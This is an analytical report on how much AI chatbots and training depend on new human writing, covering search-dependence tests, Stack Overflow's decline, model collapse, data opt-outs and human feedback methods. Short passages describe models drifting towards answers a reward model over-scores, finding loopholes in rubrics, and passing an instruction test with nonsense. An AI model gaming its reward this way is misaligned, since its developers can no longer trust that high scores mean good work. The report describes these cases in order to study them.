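Question format explains much of the spread in scores without search. A score of 56% on a question with two possible verdicts shows almost no knowledge, because guessing would get about 50%, whereas 21.5% on questions that call for a written answer shows a fair amount. Subtracting the guessing rate makes the two scores easier to compare. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Walters and colleagues left out replies in which the model declined to answer, which makes the scores without search higher than if refusals counted as failures.

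The age of the facts matters just as much. Kale's questions cover facts that the models could have learned in training, so search helps mostly by supplying what they failed to learn or recall. The gain from search is therefore a poor measure of how much the models depend on new writing.

Models can also infer some recent facts from older ones. Zhang and colleagues asked which US agency carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock in 2025. Many leading models correctly named the CIA without searching, apparently because of its long history of covert operations abroad. Same-day news often concerns people and disputes already covered in a model's training data, which may help explain why the chatbots did so well on the BBC questions without search.

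Outdated knowledge can also push a model's score below chance. Walters and colleagues presented claims in pairs, one with the current fact and one with the outdated fact. A model that relies on its memory will reject the true claim and accept the false one. Google's gemma-4-31b got 77.2% right with search and 45.7% without it, where guessing would get 50%. Its dependence was therefore 1.16.

### How the test can mislead

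#### The model doesn't search

A model with a search tool may not use it. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial products on questions drawn from two days of news in November 2025. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 questions, though it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. Its overall accuracy was 42% with search available and 39% without, which could be mistaken for evidence that fresh content hardly matters. GPT-5 mini searched on more than 90% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% without search to 83% with it.

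Part of that gap may come from the test itself. Because of a difference in the code, Mistral Small was told to search only for current information or obscure facts, and GPT-5 mini was not. The two products that searched most were also less reliable when a question contained no hint of time, such as a year or the word "latest".

An evaluator can get around this by adding a third run in which the model has to search. Comparing its results with those from the run without search shows how much fresh content could contribute. To measure how much users would lose today, the evaluator can compare the normal setting with the run without search.

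#### The model doesn't use what it finds

Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Across the seven model configurations that worked from a fixed set of search results, answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. In a smaller test on athletes who had changed clubs, gemma-4-31b accepted the old club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page itself, and in none when the researchers gave it the page.

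The search tool can matter as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on Zhang and colleagues' questions with a search tool that the researchers built, but only 40% with Anthropic's own. Since it scored 13% without search, its dependence was 0.84 with the researchers' tool and about 0.68 with Anthropic's. The researchers couldn't control how many searches Anthropic's tool made. Kale found a similar gap on questions whose answers had recently changed. The models scored 61–71% with their built-in search and 85–91% when Kale's program gave them a summary of the top two Google results.

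Poor searching therefore lowers measured dependence even when the pages are available. The lower figure is correct for someone deciding whether to buy the product as it is, but unreliable for a publisher estimating what its articles could be worth to a better product.

#### The questions are too easy to guess

Without search, the products that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested often chose the option "not enough information to answer". When they did answer, they were right 69–79% of the time on questions with four substantive options, even though, as far as the researchers knew, the news dated from after the products' training. They may have scored this well because the wrong options were unconvincing.

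Older tests of current knowledge have a related problem. FreshQA, for example, keeps the same questions and updates the answers when the world changes, but many of the answers change slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that, without search, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74% of FreshQA's questions, compared with 20.5% of their own questions.

Test questions should be about as easy to guess as real requests, which usually means asking for free-form answers. An evaluator shouldn't remove every guessable question, because users ask those too, and a product that can infer the answer depends less on new pages.

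#### Search also finds old pages

Switching off search removes a model's access to all web pages, old or new. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on looking up entries in the official list of dangerous goods for shipping. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 32% without search and 82% with it, which gives a dependence of about 0.6. But the list already exists, so the model could keep consulting it even if nobody wrote anything new.

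A better test of fresh content would leave search on and hide only pages published after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could still search older writing. This is harder than switching search off, because dates on web pages are unreliable and sites often update old pages. Existing tests that compare results with search on and off come closest to this when every question is about a very recent event, as in the BBC and *LIVENEWSBENCH* tests.

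### How many real requests use search

Tests made up only of recent facts show how switching off search affects answers when a user needs fresh content. To estimate the loss for a whole product, we also need to know how often users need such content.

In the chat logs that Amani and colleagues collected, 42,273 of the 690,754 exchanges with ChatGPT, or about 6%, involved a web search. The shares were 5.6% for Grok, 4.8% for DeepSeek and 2.6% for Claude. These figures cover several years of chats, and the share rose over time on all four services, so current use is probably higher. The people who donated the logs were volunteers from a website for paid research participants, not a random sample of users.

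A commercial estimate is close to the ChatGPT figure. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions*, the analytics company Similarweb found citations in 6.8% of ChatGPT's answers on US desktop computers in May 2026. The share was 22.6% for travel and 4.8% for education.

Other published figures are much higher, partly because they count something else. MediaPost's *search fills the gaps for ai chat* reports that the share of "search-enabled sessions" ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026, according to the marketing company Semrush. A session can include many questions, so its figures aren't comparable with shares of answers. Semrush also found that the share fell in the last four months of that period, while the donated logs show a long-term rise.

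The choice of prompts can also inflate the figure. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking*, published by a marketing agency, found signs of search in 58% of ChatGPT's answers to questions that compare products or companies. It also found that some companies that monitor chatbots for advertisers appear to force a search every time, which gives nearly every answer a citation. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has sometimes added links without any visible search, so citations have become a less reliable sign of search. For ordinary use, a search rate of 5% to 10% of answers seems the most reasonable estimate, with much higher rates for travel and shopping.

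Dependence across all requests is roughly the share that use search multiplied by the dependence measured on those requests. This assumes that the other answers would be just as good without search and that typical scores are similar for both kinds of request. With 6.8% of requests using search, overall dependence is about 3.5% if the measured dependence is 0.51, and 6% if it is 0.88. For travel questions alone, the same calculation gives 12–20%.

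These are rough estimates, and the number of searches is an imperfect measure of need because some models search when they have little to gain and others answer from outdated memory when they should have searched. Amani and colleagues compared answers with and without search on their 1,000 real prompts, half of which they had selected because the original chat involved a search. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On the 140 prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its average score for factual accuracy was 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Turning search off therefore removed 0.69 of the 2.50 points it had scored above the minimum grade of 1, a dependence of about 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on far more prompts and scored slightly better on accuracy with search off, 3.41 against 3.29.

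The value of 0.28 is well below the results from news tests, as we would expect for everyday questions, but the grading was crude. In a check on 30 answers, the model's accuracy grade was within one point of the typical human grade only 67% of the time. The calculation also weights all requests equally, although a wrong answer about whether a medicine is still on sale could matter more than a hundred slightly worse restaurant suggestions.

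### Whether people wrote the retrieved pages

A new web page may be written by AI rather than a person. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports that Graphite ran three AI detectors on a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles and lists from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI had produced most of the text in 36% of new articles. The share reached 48% after two years and has stayed at around half since early 2025.

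Newspapers use much less AI text. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in 2025, which found that AI had written all or part of about 9% of new articles. AI use was more common at small local outlets, and newspapers rarely told their readers about it.

Detectors make mistakes in both directions, and false alarms matter most when the true share of AI-written articles is low. Suppose a detector catches every AI-written article but also flags 2% of human ones. If it flagged 9% of all articles, the true share would be about 7%, and if it flagged 50%, the true share would be about 49%. If the detector also missed some AI-written articles, the true share would be higher than these estimates.

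More fundamentally, detectors measure the style of a text and can't show whether it contains information a person found out. Graphite counted an article as primarily AI-generated if the detectors classed most of its text as AI-written or AI-assisted, so the half counted as AI-generated may include original reporting that a chatbot only reworded.

The share of AI text among published articles also differs from the share among the pages chatbots retrieve. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots tend to cite sites that are more popular than the average search result. In the BBC test, the most-cited source was the English Wikipedia, which volunteers edit. Chatbots also draw on Reddit and on question-and-answer sites for programmers, where people post less than they used to. An evaluator could run AI-text detectors on the retrieved pages, then trace the facts in a small sample back to whoever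 first established them.

For news, that tracing would often lead to a person even when AI wrote the page. An AI-written article about a council vote still depends on someone attending the meeting or publishing the minutes. If reporters and officials stopped supplying such facts, the AI-written articles based on them would stop being useful. Other recent facts need less human work. One of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on a particular day. A chatbot could get that from an automatic price feed without a journalist reporting it.

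## Whether new human writing is still being produced and still needed for training

Developers also train models on new writing, but a model can learn much of what it needs, such as grammar and Roman history, from text that already exists. People could therefore write much less without harming training much. Training could suffer, however, if people wrote as much as ever but stopped letting developers use their writing.

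### Whether people are writing less

The clearest fall in new human writing is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers publicly post questions and volunteers answer them. Its text has been important for training. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow's parent network of sites supplied about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to the Pile, a widely used training collection.

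OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To estimate its effect, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that had less reason to lose users to it. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users could not officially get ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, at which the free version was then poor. The researchers fitted

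$$\log(\text{posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta\,\text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t},$$

where $\alpha_p$ captures the usual size of site $p$, $\lambda_t$ captures whatever affected all five sites in week $t$, such as a holiday, and "Treated" is 1 only for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.163. Since $e^{-0.163} \approx 0.85$, Stack Overflow had about 15% fewer posts than the comparison predicted, averaged over six months. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 24%. The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023.

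The researchers call 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. They did not extend the estimate past May 2023. By then, better models were spreading, including in Russia and China, and models were improving at mathematics, so the four comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

#### The count since then

Anyone can use the Data Explorer, Stack Overflow's public query tool, to count the site's questions, but published figures for recent months disagree. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) and KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) report results from the same kind of query, run about two and a half months apart.

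| Month | Query in August 2026 | Query in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |

The tool leaves out deleted questions, so a later query should find slightly fewer. Deletions could explain why the later query found fewer for July, but not why it found more for December 2025 and June. A third count, from the blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, used a different official interface and gives 1,346 for July. Counts for recent months are best treated as approximate.

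Stack Overflow received 2,910 questions in January 2026, according to PPC Land. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026), published early that month, gave a widely read figure of about 300 a month. That is much too low, and probably covers only the first few days of January.

None of this changes the overall picture. KIberblick gives 969 questions for September 2026, against 109,120 in November 2022, a fall of about 99%.

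#### How much of the fall is due to AI

Stack Overflow was shrinking well before ChatGPT. Questions peaked in March 2014 at about 207,000, and many users blame the later decline on moderators who closed beginners' questions as duplicates. Yearly totals reported by PPC Land can be used to roughly separate this earlier decline from any effect of ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 8% a year, from 2.18 million to 1.34 million. It then fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. At the old rate, programmers would have asked about a million questions in 2025, but they asked only 109,000.

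Factors other than AI contributed to that gap of some 900,000 questions. Moderators went on strike in June 2023 over the company's policy on AI-written posts, so Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* against attributing the whole change after 2022 to AI. But the strike can't explain the 25% estimate, because the data behind that estimate end in May 2023. The old trend and the strike together also seem far too small to explain a 99% fall. AI probably accounts for most of the fall, but nobody has a good estimate of the share.

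#### Which contributors left

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little sign that the missing questions were only trivial ones, whose loss would matter little for training. Votes per post barely changed, and posts by experienced users fell by about a fifth, compared with only 8% for first-time users. Posting fell most for popular programming languages, the ones most common in models' training data.

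Later studies differ on who is leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. But according to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), a study of seven sites in the same network found little change among regulars, while the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half on the sites where AI answers questions best. The studies cover different sites and measure different things, so they could both be right. Losing newcomers matters more in the long run, because today's beginners would be answering questions in five years.

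The decline may also reinforce itself. Before ChatGPT's release, Wachs and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen questions on Stack Overflow. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the people who had asked those questions answered someone else's, compared with 16.3% of people whose questions weren't chosen. This was partly because upvotes made questions more visible and so more likely to be answered, and people who had received help were more likely to give it. A site with few visitors has fewer votes and answers to offer, so fewer of the people who ask questions there probably go on to answer them.

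Stack Overflow's own account is more optimistic. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a company reply saying that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking harder questions and coming to check AI answers. That may be true of the people who still visit, but the number of questions has fallen from 109,000 a month to about 1,000, and quality would have to improve very greatly to make up for that.

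#### Wikipedia and Reddit

Wikipedia has lost readers, but the evidence that it has lost writers to AI is weak. PPC Land reports that human traffic fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because of automated crawlers. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) examined views, visitors, edits and editors in twelve language editions soon after ChatGPT's release and found no fall in any of them. Views and visitors grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available, which could be an early sign that people were using it instead of Wikipedia. Researchers were already trying to explain Wikipedia's shortage of editors in 2013, long before ChatGPT.

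On Stack Overflow, the person who needs an answer also writes the question, so the site often loses a contribution when that person uses a chatbot instead. Readers who switch from Wikipedia to a chatbot don't affect the number of articles, at least at first. But Wikipedia's editors usually start as readers, so losing readers could eventually reduce contributions there too.

Reddit provides the best contrary evidence. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 20% within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release. Wachs and colleagues' summary of the same research says that Reddit's programming communities had no comparable drop, and the suggested reason is their stronger social ties. People go to Reddit partly to talk to each other, and a correct answer from a chatbot doesn't replace that. However,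 the comparison covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release, and the technology has improved greatly since then.

Contributors may also leave because they object to how companies use their work, which reduces supply even where AI hasn't replaced that work. On Unsplash, a site for free photographs, people uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures went into an AI training dataset, according to research that Wachs and colleagues cite.

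Stack Overflow is a poor guide to human writing in general because it offered quick factual answers to strangers, which is what chatbots do best. Much of what its users used to write, such as descriptions of bugs, has also moved to conversations with chatbots, which only the chatbot's developer can learn from.

### How a model ages

After a model's knowledge cutoff, software libraries rename their commands and people start writing about things that had no name when the developer collected the data. The model gets worse at predicting new text, even though the model itself has not changed.

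In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse language models perform without recent training text. They trained two sets of models on equal amounts of text. One set's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included text from the test period, 2018 and 2019. They compared the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. On one collection of news articles, perplexity was 18.4 for the up-to-date model and 16% higher, at 21.3, for the outdated one. On another collection the gap was 6%. The outdated models did worse the later the test text was written, and making them larger did not solve the problem.

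This kind of average hides how uneven the damage is. Most words in a news story are as predictable as they were two years earlier, and the errors are concentrated in new names and changed facts. On questions that ask only about changed facts, like those of Walters and colleagues, the loss of accuracy can be nearly total.

Search can fix many of these errors if somebody has written the correction. Stack Overflow threads, for example, often included a later comment that the solution no longer worked from version 3 onward. KIberblick points out that programmers now write very little such material for new tools, and considers it an open question whether models can make up for the lack with documentation and code alone. An agent that can run the code has some advantage because it can test whether a command works, although it can't check facts such as who runs PayPal this way.

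### Model collapse

Another worry is that as AI text fills the web, models will train on each other's output and get worse with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse.

1. A developer trains a model on human text. The text is a finite sample, so some rare facts and expressions are missing or too scarce for the model to learn.
2. The model generates a new body of text. Common material appears often, and some of the remaining rare material doesn't appear at all.
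3. The developer trains the next model only on that output. Whatever dropped out is gone, because no later model has a source to recover it from.
4. Each repetition loses more, and each model's mistakes become the next one's facts.

Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A random sample of 1,000 pages will miss it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A subject on a tenth of the pages is practically certain to appear. The output therefore becomes more uniform before it becomes obviously wrong, and tests of common knowledge may not detect the early stages.

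Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. After several generations, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original human text in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

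#### The reply

Developers don't delete the human text they have when they generate more. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in every generation with adding new synthetic data to everything collected before. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could work out the result exactly. If $E_1$ is the error of the first model, trained on real data, then after $n$ generations

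$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{add}} \le \left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right)E_1 < 1.65\,E_1.$$

When each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of new random error. When data accumulate instead, the batch added in generation $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so it adds only $1/i^2$ as much squared error, and the sum over all generations never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.65) times what one generation adds under replacement.

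In their experiments with small language models, errors also grew when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. These experiments are only indirect evidence about human writing, because their "real" text was a set of children's stories that OpenAI's models had written.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this, concluding that training data with even 1% synthetic content can cause collapse. The disagreement is largely about what "collapse" means, and both results can be true and would matter to a developer. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that the error stays below a fixed limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues show that it may stop falling as the dataset grows, so that collecting ten times as much mixed data improves the model little.

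Their analysis also treats synthetic text as a flawed copy of real text, whereas developers choose what to generate and discard bad output. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a large set of training runs, including some that mixed one-third web text rephrased by a model with two-thirds ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on this mixture reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was worse. The best mixture was still mostly human text, although that text did not have to be new.

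Collapse is therefore a weaker argument for continuing human input than people often assume. An archive of human text from before 2022 protects against it and requires no new writing. But the archive doesn't prevent a model's knowledge from becoming outdated. A developer who kept training on it, with any amount of good synthetic text, could avoid collapse completely and still have a model with no information about the 2030s.

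### Training without the sites that opt out

Many publishers still produce new writing but tell AI companies' crawlers not to collect it, usually in a file called robots.txt. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance a model loses when its developer obeys, which they call the data compliance gap.

Researchers started with a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that blocked at least one AI crawler on a list as of January 2025. This cut the text by 8%, mostly news, science and medical material. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the full collection and one on the reduced collection, using 100 billion tokens for each. Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5%, and the one trained on the reduced collection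 averaged 42.8%. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6%.

By the formula for dependence, the loss is zero or very slightly negative. But the tests were not very sensitive. On one test with five options per question, both models scored between 20% and 21%, which is what guessing would score, so that test could not have shown a loss. The compliant model's small lead also comes entirely from one test with two options. Without that test, the other model is ahead by 0.3 points.

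One reason for the small gap is that other sites copy big publishers' articles. Fan and colleagues searched for long passages that also appeared on the *New York Times* site, and found them in 0.35% of documents in the full collection and 0.27% in the compliant one. About three-quarters of the matches remained after the removal. Chatbots relied on other sites in the same way when they answered questions about BBC stories without citing the BBC.

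#### Specialised knowledge

The compliant model did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims written to mislead it. The researchers suggest that scientific and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspapers help a model resist false claims.

In another test, for medicine, a compliant model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens continued training on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of public health and science claims. Adding back news sites, or mathematics and science sites, had no consistent effect on tests of those subjects.

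The medical gain is a modest 1.6 points, but its importance depends on the baseline. PubMedQA asks for yes, no or maybe, so random guessing gets 33%, and dependence on the excluded sites is $1.6/29.7$, or about 0.05. A model that always answered yes would get about 55%, and against that baseline dependence is about 0.2. The result also needs repeating, because in a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in all, the medical sites made no difference to PubMedQA scores.

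These figures may be too low for commercial systems. Larger models retain more rare facts, so they may lose more when a source disappears, as Jia and Nagaraj's study of pirated books also suggests. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap they found changes with model size. They also removed only the sites that had opted out so far, along with those sites' old pages. The experiment shows that a developer can do without some publishers while the rest remain, but not what would happen if everybody stopped writing. Most of its tests would not have detected that loss, because they cover things that were known years ago.

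### The stock of human text

Even if people keep writing, developers may want more text than exists. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a forecast from the research group Epoch AI, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for text quality and for training on the same text several times. The forecast gave an 80% probability that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032 if the growth of training datasets continued.

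The forecast date depends heavily on how much text developers choose to use for a model of a given size. They often train a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient for training alone, because a small model costs less to run. Under the forecast, the stock would run out by 2027 if developers used five times the most efficient amount of text, and in 2025 if they used 100 times that amount.

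The forecast came from a group that had already had to revise an earlier one. In 2022 the group expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and papers, and that models could learn from the same text several times with little harm. These findings, rather than any increase in writing, pushed the group's date for high-quality text back to about 2028.

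Training sets have continued to grow. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used for the previous version, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). That is 12% of the central estimate of the stock, or 36% of the low one. But the total includes trillions of tokens that Alibaba's own models generated, as well as text that a model extracted from PDFs, so not all of it is human text from the open web. The training summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are too vague to show how close those companies are to the limit.

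The forecast did not account for this change in the mixture. Villalobos and colleagues left out synthetic data because, as of 2024, it had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and code. They also left out private data. Developers now use both, so models could keep improving even if developers exhaust public human text. Villalobos and colleagues themselves expected developers to find ways around the shortage. In 2024 the leading laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and the group thought a shortage of text would reverse that.

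## Measuring the role of paid labels, demonstrations and grading criteria

A model learns a lot about tax law from web text, but much less about how to answer a worried taxpayer well. Developers pay people to write good answers, compare a model's attempts, or list what a good answer must contain. A finished model keeps what it learned from these people, so researchers measure their role by training two copies of a model, one on people's judgments and one on a substitute, and comparing the results.

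### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The classic account of RLHF is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

1. **Demonstrations.** People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains a pretrained model to imitate them. InstructGPT's training set had about 13,000 requests with such answers.
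2. **Paired comparisons.** The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 requests, which works out at between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.
3. **A reward model.** The developer trains a second model to give each answer a score, $r$, that predicts people's choices:

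$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

If answer $a$ scores 2 points higher than $b$, the reward model predicts that people will choose $a$ 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

4. **Reinforcement learning.** The first model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, it looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

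$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{demo}}),$$

where $x$ is a request and $y$ an answer. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from $\pi_{\text{demo}}$, the model that came out of the first step. Without it, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores highly only because people never compared anything like them.

The last step used about 31,000 more requests but needed no new human labels, because the reward model scored the answers. Although the amount of data was small, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but no such training.

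### What the substitutes leave for people to do

#### AI feedback

A model can take over the comparisons in the second step. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a short list of written principles and had it choose the less harmful of two answers in about 183,000 comparisons. People still chose the more helpful answer in about 135,000 other comparisons. Somebody also had to write the principles and check that the model applied them as intended. That takes far less time than labelling, but a mistake in one sentence of the principles can affect every comparison the model makes.

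#### Verifiable rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the best-documented case of training on automatic checks. The company trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, using problems with checkable answers and no human demonstrations of reasoning. It rewarded the model only for using the required format and for answering correctly, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code against tests. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

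R1-Zero also mixed languages and was hard to follow. For the version it released for general use, DeepSeek began with several thousand worked examples, which people had helped clean up, and later added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The R1-Zero experiment shows that a developer does not need human demonstrations of reasoning where a program can check the result. People still have to write the problems and the checks, although many of both already exist for school and competition mathematics.

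A check also covers only what its author thought to test. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe a widely used test of instruction-following that a model can pass by writing nonsense, as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c".

#### Rubrics

For medical advice and other work that no program can check, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward. A judge model checks each criterion, and the reward is

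$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion.

One of their rubrics concerns the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Choosing the weights for its criteria requires medical judgment. Four of the criteria are the right formula (weight 5), a cautious first dose of about 150 units (5), the reason for correcting only part of the problem at first (4) and the steps of the calculation (3). An answer that correctly calculated the full 780 units but recommended giving it all at once would still earn $8/17$, or 0.47, on those four criteria, even though following that advice could harm the patient.

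Writing a good rubric takes time. At Surge AI, the data company where Mehta and colleagues work, one expert writes the request, a reference answer and the criteria, and a second expert reviews them. The first expert also tests each criterion on the judge model, first with an answer that should pass and then with an edited version that should fail. One criterion required a poet to avoid alliteration, and the judge model flagged "his heart", so the expert had to define alliteration.

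A rubric becomes less useful as models in training find loopholes in its criteria and develop faults it doesn't cover, so *CARE* (2026) argues for updating rubrics during training. A model could write the updates, but writing rubrics becomes ongoing work either way.

#### Simulated workplaces

Developers now pay people to build simulated workplaces where agents can practise. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, by 科技迷M (2026), draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. Some had joined teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers who acted out a business project and produced a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts. One project was about an invented mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then looked for tasks in this material that a model couldn't do, and wrote ideal answers and rubrics for them. A model can practise in the finished simulation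 many times without anyone watching, but building it takes the experts days of work.

### Swapping experts for models

In an older experiment, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained models to summarise text using either people's comparisons of summaries or an AI model's. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on human feedback to those from a model trained without either kind of feedback 73% of the time. For the one trained on AI feedback, the figure was 71%. The two tied when raters compared them directly. For summaries, which are easy to judge, human comparisons added almost nothing over the AI model's.

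Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 3,500 of the prompts, changing only where the rubrics came from, and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained with the physicians' rubrics, 32.0% with rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote without help, and 35.9% with rubrics that o3-mini based on reference answers. It scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that gave marks out of ten without a rubric.

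Against that last baseline, dependence on the physicians' rubrics is $(34.8 - 32.0)/(34.8 - 23.9)$, or about 0.26. It falls to roughly zero if o3-mini has the reference answers, but those answers also supply expert knowledge. The choice of model to write the rubrics matters too. In a closely related run without reference answers, rubrics by GPT-4o brought the score to 34.2%.

These gaps are all too small to support firm conclusions. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used what appears to be nearly the same training setup, with o3-mini and reference answers, and it scored 37.2%, 1.3 points more than the first time. They work at Scale AI, which sells human training data, so their finding that physicians' rubrics had no clear advantage does not help sell the company's products.

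#### A test where people did much better

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human-written criteria improve grading by AI models. Seven models judged 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The models used either their own criteria or criteria that annotators had written from the request without seeing the answers. Every model was 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human criteria than with its own.

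The table applies the dependence formula to these results and some others. "Substitute" is the score after a model took over the human work.

| Test | What people supplied | With people | Substitute | Baseline | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | Comparisons | 73% | 71% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Gunjal and colleagues, no reference answers | Rubrics | 34.8% | 32.0% | 23.9% | 0.26 |
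| Gunjal and colleagues, with reference answers | Rubrics | 34.8% | 35.9% | 23.9% | −0.10 |
| RubricBench, Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Rubrics | 82.5% | 60.4% | 50% | 0.68 |
| RubricBench, GPT-5.1 as judge | Rubrics | 82.9% | 54.6% | 50% | 0.86 |

The RubricBench figures are high partly because Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Ordinary answers are easier to tell apart. Accuracy at choosing between two answers is also only an indirect measure of the quality of a trained model, which can improve even when its judge makes many mistakes.

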